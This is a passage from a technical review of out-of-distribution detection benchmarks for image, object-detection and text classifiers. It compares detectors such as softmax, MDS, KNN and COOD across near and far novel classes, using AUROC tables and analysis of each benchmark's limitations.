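Rankings also changed between the older test sets and NINCO. For a higher-resolution version of the same transformer, the best detector changed from ViM to MDS. Relative MDS, which subtracts a picture's distance from the average of all the training data, rose from sixth place to second. With softmax as the score, transformers pretrained with CLIP did best on the older sets, but ConvNeXt-B beat them on NINCO. These changes are weaker evidence about contamination, because NINCO also has different classes.

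Cleaning does not remove the difference between near and far classes. The table gives the false positive rates of four networks on the cleaned samples of SSB-Easy and SSB-Hard, using softmax:

| Network | Pretraining | SSB-Easy, cleaned | SSB-Hard, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 30.5% | 51.0% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | ImageNet-21K | 34.4% | 54.8% |
| Swin V2-B | none | 57.0% | 77.4% |
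| ViT-B | none | 55.6% | 78.4% |

Each figure is based on fewer than 240 pictures, but the gap is at least 20 points for every network. On average, classes that are close to the training classes in WordNet really are harder to detect.

Label error doesn't explain the worst results in NINCO either. The best detector missed nearly all the Galápagos fur seals, even though the pictures contain enough information to tell them from sea lions. A transformer trained on the ImageNet-21K labels classified 92% of the pictures as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions.

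### Removing doubtful classes: ImageNet-OOD

Another weakness of NINCO, according to Yang and colleagues, is that its pictures come from outside ImageNet, so they may differ from the training pictures in appearance as well as in class. Their own test set, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes, all from ImageNet-21K, whose photographs were collected in the same way as those of the training classes.

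To avoid contamination, they narrowed down the classes in several steps:

1. Remove the ImageNet-1K classes and all their hypernyms and hyponyms.
2. Remove everything under "organism" in WordNet, because everyday and biological terms overlap there in ways that the hierarchy does not record.
3. Replace each training class with the broadest term that still separates it from the other training classes, and remove new classes that fall under that term.
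4. Look at 50 random pictures from each remaining class and keep only classes that people can tell apart from the training classes.
5. Review the remaining pictures for labelling mistakes.

In the third step, Yang and colleagues leave out ambiguous cases. For example, a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat then counts as an unfamiliar kind of animal, and it is unclear whether a detector should flag it.

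Selecting the classes by hand took 20 hours and the final review took six, much less work than checking each picture against 1,000 classes. But ImageNet-OOD contains no organisms, such as viceroys or fur seals, and few close relatives of the training classes. It avoids doubtful labels partly by leaving out the classes that are hardest to detect, so it cannot be used to measure how hard detection is for the classes nearest the training classes. NINCO includes such classes but has only 64 classes in total.

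Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table shows average AUROCs for seven of the detectors. The first two columns compare new classes with ordinary ImageNet-1K pictures. In the last column, the training-class pictures are the paintings, cartoons and sketches of ImageNet-R.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD, with art as the known pictures |
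|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.404 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.389 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.359 |
| Maximum cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.363 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.462 |
| KNN | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.369 |

On OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from another collection, ASH beats softmax by 5.5 points. ASH loses this lead on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector beats softmax by more than 0.9 points. Every value in the last column is below 0.5, so these detectors usually score a drawing of a known object as more novel than a photograph of a new one, though softmax makes this mistake least often.

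Yang and colleagues found that the maximum logit and softmax rank the ImageNet-OOD pictures almost identically, so the maximum logit's small gain over softmax does not come from better detection of new classes either. It comes from ranking training-class pictures that the classifier labels wrongly higher than softmax does. This helps when the aim is to find new classes, but hurts when the aim is to catch the classifier's mistakes, where softmax leads by 2.8 points.

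The conclusion that newer detectors bring little benefit depends on which detectors and networks one tests. Results on NINCO support it for some of the same detectors. On a ResNet-50 without extra pretraining, softmax has a mean AUROC of 0.815, and the maximum logit, energy and ViM are all within 0.003 of it. But relative MDS, which Yang and colleagues did not test, reaches 0.850. On a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, MDS reaches 0.950 and softmax only 0.872. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretrained networks did better because some NINCO classes also exist in ImageNet-21K, and found no clear sign of this.

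Researchers still use cleaned and uncleaned test sets together. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists the cleaned sets NINCO and ImageNet-OOD among its datasets, along with ImageNet-O, where a fifth of the images show training classes.

### Meaning or appearance

Yang and colleagues conclude that modern detectors respond more to a change in appearance than to a new class. The Incremental Shift paper, whose benchmark grades pictures with CLIP, concludes that semantic distance is the main influence, because AUROC changed much more along the benchmark's semantic scale than along its style scale.

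One experiment on ImageNet-OOD is similar enough to a difficulty curve to compare directly. Yang and colleagues divided ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R into 100 groups each by distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K picture, measured with a network trained without labels on a separate photo collection. Detection improved with distance in both sets, but at equal distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected ImageNet-R's artworks of known objects better than ImageNet-OOD's photographs of new ones.

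They also tried five ResNet-50 networks with random weights, which had not learned any classes. A sound detector should perform at chance on such a network, and the detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD. But the detectors tended to flag blurred pictures as novel and to accept noisy ones, so appearance alone can change the scores. The chance-level result on ImageNet-OOD also supports the claim that its pictures look much like the training pictures.

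The two studies changed different things:

| | Incremental Shift | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with changed style | new classes | training classes |
| Range of styles | ordinary ImageNet-21K photographs, plus a generated set | art, sketches, blur, noise and other corruptions |
| Closest novel classes | kept, without a check by hand | mostly removed |
| Tested on | eight detectors, one ResNet-50 | nine detectors, 13 convolutional networks |

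Most of the disagreement comes from these choices. ImageNet-21K photographs vary much less in style than art and sketches. On the generated set, where the styles are stronger, five of the eight detectors did better as the style became more unusual. This agrees with the ImageNet-OOD result.

The choice of classes also makes the two conclusions differ more. The nearest levels of Incremental Shift contain many pictures that show training classes, which lowers the AUROC there and makes the semantic slope steeper. ImageNet-OOD leaves out most of the nearest classes, so its novel pictures cover a smaller range of semantic distance.

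Changes of meaning and changes of style also have no common unit, so one level on a scale of meaning can't be equated with one level on a scale of style. A network that measures distance may give more weight to one than to the other. The results are compatible if detectors respond to both, and large changes of style affect them more than modest changes of meaning. To settle which matters more, researchers would need hand-checked pictures of both training and novel classes in the same set of styles.

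### When the model has seen almost everything

A clean label doesn't guarantee that a picture shows something new to a vision-language model. CLIP, for example, has probably seen most ImageNet-21K classes in pretraining. Two recent benchmarks address this problem in different ways.

Noda and colleagues still count a class as novel if it is missing from the list of names, but they choose missing classes that are as similar as possible to the listed ones. Their benchmark, ImageNet-X, uses WordNet to divide ImageNet-1K into 500 known and 500 novel classes, which fall under 558 parent terms.

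The two halves are closer for some classes than for others. The 1,000 classes fall under 558 parents, so at least 116 parents must have only one class. If fewer did, there would be more than 1,000 classes. The classes under those parents have no sibling in the other half.

The nine CLIP-based detectors had AUROCs between 0.674 and 0.810 on ImageNet-X. For five of them, the table compares these results with those on two older groups of test sets. MCM applies softmax to CLIP's similarities, NegLabel and EOE add names of things outside the known classes, and IDPrompt learns its prompts from one example picture per class.

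| Detector | iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O | SSB-Hard and NINCO | ImageNet-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.905 | 0.637 | 0.743 |
| NegLabel | 0.948 | 0.704 | 0.722 |
| EOE | 0.931 | 0.679 | 0.771 |
| CLIPN-A | 0.938 | 0.825 | 0.771 |
| IDPrompt | 0.904 | 0.604 | 0.674 |

Eight of the nine detectors do better on ImageNet-X than on SSB-Hard and NINCO combined, although ImageNet-X was meant to be a stricter test of small differences in meaning. Contamination may be part of the reason, since SSB-Hard supplies about nine tenths of the combined pictures and CLIP may correctly recognise the training classes in many of them. Having 500 known names in ImageNet-X instead of 1,000 could also help, because a new picture has fewer names to match by mistake.

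In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) present OODConceptBench, which tests whether a model recognises a concept at all instead of using a list of known classes to define what is new. They wrote 560 short phrases in seven categories, including fine-grained textures, cultural concepts, fictional things and concepts affected by the passage of time. They then found pictures by web search or made them with image generators.

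An early CLIP model, ViT-B/32, filtered the pictures. A picture was kept only if it was farther from a set of ImageNet-1K references than about 95% of ordinary pictures are, and also far from a smaller set based on ImageNet-21K. This left 30,752 pictures, called L1. A harder subset, L2, contains the 14,285 that match their own phrases least well.

Some of the phrases are close to ImageNet-1K class names. In CLIP's text space, the cosine similarity between a phrase and the closest class name ranges from 0.42 to 0.94, with a median of 0.71. The median is the same for L1 and L2, so greater distance from the training classes does not explain why the harder subset is harder.

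A model counts as recognising a concept if the similarity between the picture and the concept's phrase is above a threshold. Luo and colleagues set each model's threshold so that about 5% of unrelated background pictures would exceed it for any phrase. The 37 models recognised between 1.3% and 79.8% of L1, and between 0.5% and 59.6% of L2. Models from 2021 averaged 22.8% on L2 and those from 2025 averaged 52.4%, though the average did not rise every year. These are recognition rates, so they cannot be compared with AUROCs for detecting new classes.

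All 37 models did worse on L2 than on L1, but the size of the drop partly reflects how the subset was made. The CLIP model that selected the pictures fell from 60.5% to 15.0%, while the four SigLIP 2 models from 2025 fell by about 20 points on average. ImageNet-O has the same problem.

Label errors may also be more common in L2. The researchers removed unreadable files by hand but kept the phrase that came with each picture, including any mismatches from web search. A picture that doesn't show its concept will match its phrase poorly, and the last filter selects poor matches. Web pictures make up 62% of L2 but 48% of L1. Search errors could explain the difference, though real web photographs may also just be harder. Checking the pictures by hand, as was done for NINCO, would show how many of these failures come from the models rather than the labels.

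Luo and colleagues also ran an ordinary detection test with a fixed set of known classes. With pet breeds as the known classes, the AUROC was 0.830 on L1 and 0.831 on L2. With CIFAR-100, it was 0.395 and 0.402, which is worse than chance. A picture that is harder to recognise is therefore not necessarily easier or harder to flag as new. The choice of known classes matters far more here than the difference between L1 and L2.

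## Graded tests with species, object detection and text

Nearly all the results so far come from classifiers of everyday photographs, for which researchers had to choose a measure of distance between classes. Biologists already have one for living things, because they group species into genera, genera into families, and families into orders.

With species, the closest novel classes also matter in practice. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for biodiversity monitoring, cites an estimate that about 90% of Earth's species are unknown. An automatic insect camera will therefore photograph species that no training set contains, and many of these will be relatives of known species.

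### Steps in the family tree

Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, built a seven-level test from iNat2021, a collection of 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. They count the steps, or "hops", from a novel species up to the first group it shares with any training species. This is a nearest-class rule, like the one for WordNet. In the bird version, the network learns 745 bird species, and the novel species fall into these levels:

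| Hops | Smallest shared group | Novel species |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | genus | 297 |
| 2 | family | 180 |
| 3 | order | 170 |
| 4 | class (birds) | 94 |
| 5 | phylum | 930 |
| 6 | kingdom (animals) | 2,972 |
| 7 | none of these | 4,607 |

Lang and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so none of the novel species could leak in through pretraining, as can happen with ImageNet-21K.

They found that the best detector depends on how far the new species are from the training classes. Scores based on the classifier's output, such as the maximum logit, did best on the closest species. This agrees with the ResNet-50 and VGG-13 results on near data.

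How much a training method helps also depends on the distance. When the researchers trained a network to name the genus, family and higher groups as well as the species, it became better at detecting distant novel classes but hardly any better at detecting close ones. They then penalised features that reveal the higher groups instead, so that the network had to rely on details specific to each species. This raised AUROC on the closest species by up to 2% in relative terms.

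Hops measure how closely species are related, which only roughly predicts how similar they look. The viceroy and the monarch are in the same family but different genera, so they are two hops apart. The queen butterfly is in the monarch's genus, one hop away, but it looks less like a monarch than the viceroy does.

### DNA distance

Impiö and Raitoharju (2024), in *Improving Taxonomic Image-based Out-of-distribution Detection With DNA Barcodes*, used a continuous measure of relatedness. A DNA barcode is a short stretch of a standard gene that differs between species. The simplest distance between two barcodes is the share of positions at which they differ. The Kimura distance, which biologists use more often, treats two kinds of mutation separately:

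d = −½ ln(1 − 2P − Q) − ¼ ln(1 − 2Q)

P is the share of positions with a transition (a swap between A and G or between C and T), and Q is the share with any other swap. If P is 0.10 and Q is 0.05, the simple distance is 0.15 and the Kimura distance is about 0.17. In this study, the two distances gave almost the same results.

The 460,009 pictures show 9,631 small freshwater animals from Finland in 39 classes: 26 species, 12 genera and one family. The researchers trained 39 networks, each on 38 of the classes, and treated the remaining class as novel. They took one barcode per class from a public database. For a genus or family they picked a species at random, which makes those distances less exact.

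They had in mind a laboratory that can sequence a whole sample at once and learn that it contains an unfamiliar species, but not which photographs show it. If the classifier tends to mistake a new species for its closest relative, the laboratory can start by checking the photographs classified as that relative.

The researchers tried two ways of using this idea. The first sorts all the pictures by how close their predicted class is to the new species in DNA, and uses the ordinary detection score only to order pictures with the same label. The second starts with the 40% of pictures that look most novel by the ordinary score, sorts those by DNA, and then does the same with the rest. These are the averages over the 39 classes, with the maximum logit as the ordinary score:

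| Order of the pictures | AUROC | Known pictures flagged when 95% of novel ones are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit only | 0.801 | 49.3% |
| DNA first | 0.806 | 46.8% |
| Most novel-looking 40% first, then DNA | 0.856 | 33.7% |

DNA alone barely changes the average AUROC, but it raises the standard deviation across classes from 0.13 to 0.18. With the second method, the standard deviation falls to 0.06. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers found the best cut-off, 40%, on the same 39 classes.

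They also checked directly whether the classifier confuses related animals. For each novel class, they recorded the share of its pictures that the classifier assigned to each known class and compared this with the DNA distance between the two classes. The correlation was −0.38, so the classifier confused closer relatives more often, but distance accounts for only about a seventh of the variation (0.38² ≈ 0.14). The calculation leaves out pairs of classes that the classifier never confused.

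Two classes show how much the relation varies. The network labelled 95% of the pictures of *Polycentropus irroratus*, a caddisfly, as its closest relative in DNA, another species of the same genus. This class gained the most from the method. Detection of *Sphaerium*, a genus of small clams, was worse with DNA than without it. The network labelled 41% of its pictures as *Oxyethira*, a genus of tiny caddisflies whose DNA is the second most distant from that of *Sphaerium* among the known classes.

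Impiö and Raitoharju say that DNA and appearance are often linked, "especially for genus-level outliers", but they don't score new species in known genera separately from new genera. The caddisfly result suggests that the method works well when a new class shares its genus with a known class, but this is a single case.

The correlation also shows only which classes the mistakes fall into and doesn't measure how many there are. A new species could have a close relative among the known classes and still get scores low enough to make it easy to flag. Drawing a difficulty curve would require plotting the AUROC of each of the 39 held-out classes against its distance to the nearest known class.

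### Three levels of wildlife pictures

*COOD*, by Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues, does give results by level. Its main graded test uses a classifier of 972 kinds of vertebrates found in Norway. The method, combined out-of-distribution detection (COOD), feeds 19 scores, including the maximum softmax probability and several nearest-neighbour distances, into a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Unlike most of the detectors discussed so far, COOD is trained on examples of novel pictures.

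The table shows the share of novel pictures flagged when the detector wrongly flags 1% of the known pictures that the classifier labels correctly. This threshold is much stricter than usual.

| Level | Novel pictures | Maximum softmax | COOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | vertebrates from outside Norway | 28.7% | 65.7% |
| Mid | Norwegian organisms other than vertebrates | 57.7% | 91.3% |
| Far | ImageNet pictures not labelled as organisms | 55.3% | 94.6% |

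The near level is clearly the hardest for both detectors. From the mid level to the far level, COOD improves slightly, while the maximum softmax probability gets slightly worse. Each of these two levels has more than 5,600 test pictures, so the softmax result is probably not due to chance.

The far pictures also come from a different source than the field photographs, which should make them easier to flag. But some may contain organisms that their labels don't mention, which would lower the far score. Hogeweg and colleagues found such overlaps in ImageNet.

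The reversal is larger for a second classifier, which sorts field photographs into eight broad groups such as plants and fungi. The researchers chose pictures of cars as an easy novel set because cars are unrelated to wildlife. COOD flagged 97% of the cars and 85.8% of all the pictures without organisms. The maximum softmax probability flagged only 12.1% of the cars and 19.3% of the whole group. There were only 199 car pictures, but a gap this large is still unlikely to be chance.

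COOD may also do worse at the near level because its random forest was trained on fewer than 900 novel pictures there, compared with about 23,000 at each of the mid and far levels. This shortage can't be the whole explanation, because the maximum softmax probability isn't trained on novel pictures and also does worst at the near level.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, present a newer method that also learns from extra species. They argue that an unknown insect often lies just outside the boundary of a particular known species, so their method learns a separate boundary around each known species instead of treating all unknown species as one class. It reached a mean AUROC of 0.984 on the Central American part of the *Open-Insect* benchmark.

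### Finding an object and rejecting its label

Unlike a classifier, an object-detection network must find each object and draw a box around it before naming it. It can therefore fail with an unfamiliar object either by giving it a familiar name or by overlooking it. For a self-driving car, overlooking a camel on the road may be just as dangerous as calling it a horse.

The network produces many possible boxes and keeps those in which its confidence exceeds a threshold. A novelty detector, such as the maximum softmax probability, then scores only these boxes, so it never scores an object for which the network kept no box.

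In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) built a graded test of both steps. They started from an existing benchmark whose novel pictures come from two large photo collections, COCO and Open Images. None of these pictures should show a training class, but the researchers found people or parts of people in 106 and dining tables in 142. They removed such pictures and added new ones, checking each by hand.

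For networks trained on Pascal VOC, a set of 20 everyday classes, they listed as near the novel classes that resemble a training class. Zebras are near because they resemble horses, laptops because they resemble televisions, and beds because they resemble couches. All other novel classes are far. The "farther" level uses networks trained on BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes, and tests them on pictures from the same two sources. Using CLIP similarity, they confirmed that these pictures resemble the driving scenes less than the far pictures resemble Pascal VOC.

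The scale has two weaknesses. First, the step from far to farther changes the training set and the network as well as the distance. Second, the near list includes forks, carrots and apples because they appear with the training class "dining table" rather than look like it.

The older benchmark used only AUROC and the false positive rate, calculated from whatever boxes the network produced. In one case, 59% of the pictures had no box at all, so they had no effect on the score. Montoya and colleagues added measures that start from the labelled objects. A box counts as finding an object if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover. Each unknown object then has one of three outcomes:

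all unknown objects = flagged as unknown + given a known label + not found

Unknown recall is the first group's share of the total, and the normalised open-set error is the second group's share. Their sum is the share of objects that the network found.

Averaged over networks and detectors, about 14% of the near objects were found and flagged. At the farther level, the average was about 3% for detectors that use the network's output and 9% for those that use its internal features. Montoya and colleagues summarise the difference as about 20% of near objects detected for some methods, compared with around 5% of farther ones.

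This is the opposite of the usual order in classification. The three outcomes in the table show how it comes about for Faster R-CNN, a widely used object-detection network, on the COCO pictures. The detector is GEN, which adds up √(p(1 − p)) over the class probabilities p. A high total means that the network is unsure, so GEN flags the box.

| Outcome | Near | Far | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found and flagged as unknown | 26.1% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
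| Found but given a known label | 14.3% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Not found | 59.6% | 80.3% | 95.0% |
| Share of found objects given a known label | 35% | 44% | 40% |

The network finds about 40% of the near objects, 20% of the far ones and 5% of the farther ones. As a result, more near objects are correctly flagged and more get a wrong label, as the first two rows show.

Montoya and colleagues say that near objects are easier to localise but also easier to confuse with known ones. These numbers clearly support the first claim. The second is true as a share of all objects, but the wrong labels fall from 14.3% to 2.0% mainly because the network finds fewer objects to mislabel. Among the objects it finds, the share with a wrong label is slightly lower at the near level than at the other two.

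The values in that last row depend on the detector. With KNN, about 90% of the near and far objects that the network finds get a known label, compared with 37% of the farther ones.

The reversal probably happens because training teaches the network to treat everything outside its classes as background. A zebra looks enough like a horse to pass the confidence threshold, while most unfamiliar objects do not. But the same resemblance can make it harder to reject the label "horse" for the zebra. The overall order of difficulty depends on which effect is larger. Lowering the threshold would let through more of the distant objects, so the size of the reversal depends partly on where the threshold is set.

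AUROC covers only the second step, and it shows no consistent order. These are the values for the same network and pictures:

| Detector | Near | Far | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.865 | 0.823 | 0.724 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.738 | 0.773 | 0.800 |
| MDS | 0.598 | 0.649 | 0.895 |

Energy gets worse with distance, while maximum softmax probability and MDS get better. At the farther level, the system finds and flags only 3.1% of the unknown objects when it uses MDS, even though these trends make MDS look like an excellent choice there.

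Recall changes steadily for some networks but not others. With GEN, recall falls at each step for both Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8, a smaller and faster network. RT-DETR, a transformer-based network, does not follow this pattern. With KNN, it flags 23.0% of the near objects in COCO, 6.8% of the far ones and 24.8% of the farther ones. This network had learned COCO's own classes before it was trained on Pascal VOC or the driving scenes, so the "unknown" objects were not new to it. That may explain the high figure for the farther objects, but not the low one for the far objects. On Open Images, the three values are 23.0%, 12.2% and 14.9%.

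### News, reviews and nonsense

In text classification, the usual order returns, with one large exception. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, trained RoBERTa, a language model, to sort news headlines into seven topics. They then tested eight detectors on texts at three levels, which they chose by judgement instead of a numerical distance. The table gives the AUROC for three of the detectors:

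| Novel texts | Level | Average words | Maximum softmax | KNN | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines on ten other topics | near | 10 | 0.742 | 0.801 | 0.582 |
| Tweets | near | 30 | 0.748 | 0.929 | 0.609 |
| Sentences from film reviews | far | 10 | 0.842 | 0.964 | 0.609 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | far | 133 | 0.953 | 0.995 | 0.844 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | far | 231 | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.766 |
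| Other languages | distinct | 19 | 0.951 | 0.996 | 0.693 |
| Scrambled headlines, training topics | distinct | 10 | 0.590 | 0.676 | 0.512 |
| Scrambled headlines, other topics | distinct | 10 | 0.805 | 0.887 | 0.604 |

Without the scrambled headlines, the average AUROC rises from near to far to distinct for seven of the eight detectors. DICE is the exception, with a lower score on other languages than its average on reviews. Most of the improvement is from near to far. KNN, the best detector at every level, averages 0.865 on near and 0.986 on far, which leaves little room to improve on distinct.

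Length may explain part of the rise. The training headlines have about ten words each. The film-review sentences are just as short, and Baran and colleagues suggest that this is why they are the hardest of the far texts to detect. The full reviews are more than twenty times as long as a headline, so a detector could flag them for their length alone. Image test sets have a similar problem when they differ from the training pictures in resolution or style.

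The scrambled headlines do not fit the scale. The researchers made them by replacing each headline with random words from headlines on the same topic. The results are nonsense to a reader, and the researchers grouped them with other languages as the most distinct texts. But when the words came from the training topics, the scrambled headlines were harder to detect than anything else in the table for KNN and the maximum softmax probability, and DICE was almost at chance.

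Baran and colleagues conclude that the model still behaves much like a "bag of words": its output depends mostly on which words a text contains, and little on their order, so it treats a jumble of sports words like a sports headline. The scrambled headlines are the closest texts in the test by vocabulary but among the farthest by meaning, and how hard they were to detect matched their distance in vocabulary.

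A second experiment separated changes of topic from changes of source. To change the topic, the researchers trained the model on discussions of computers, for example, and tested it on discussions of politics. To change the source, they trained it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and tested it on Yelp reviews. Energy scored higher than the maximum softmax probability when the topic changed (0.963 to 0.915) but slightly lower when the source changed (0.749 to 0.760). KNN scored higher than either method in both cases, with 0.970 for topic and 0.975 for source.

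Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAutoNLU*, extend this to a four-level scale. OpenAutoNLU is a software library that builds text classifiers automatically, and the researchers tested it on short requests such as questions to a bank. They cite Baran and colleagues for grading by distance, but define the levels more precisely:

- **Close**: requests from unseen classes in the same broad category as a training class
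- **Mid**: requests from unseen classes in other broad categories of the same dataset
- **Far**: requests from a different dataset
- **Very far**: random strings of letters

The experiments use only the last three levels, in equal numbers, and the researchers report one pooled score for each dataset. The score is F1, which combines the share of novel texts that the library catches with the share of its flags that are correct. With no labelled examples of novel texts to learn from, the library scored 0.433, 0.378, 0.515 and 0.761 on the four datasets. Because the levels are pooled, readers can't tell from these scores whether detection improves steadily from mid to very far.

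Separate scores would also need careful interpretation. The researchers chose the unseen classes at random, without regard to broad category, so the mid level probably contains some close classes. The library sets its detection threshold using random strings of letters that it generates. The very far level is therefore almost the same material that the detector was tuned on, and a high score there would be weak evidence that it can detect other distant texts.

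F1 also depends on how many known texts are in the test. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 novel texts and wrongly flags 2% of the known ones. With 500 known texts, it makes 10 false alarms and has an F1 of 0.90. With 6,000, the same detector makes 120 false alarms and its F1 falls to 0.58. This may partly explain the high score of 0.761 on SNIPS, which has only seven classes. The other three datasets have dozens of classes each, while each test has only about as many novel texts as one of the larger known classes.
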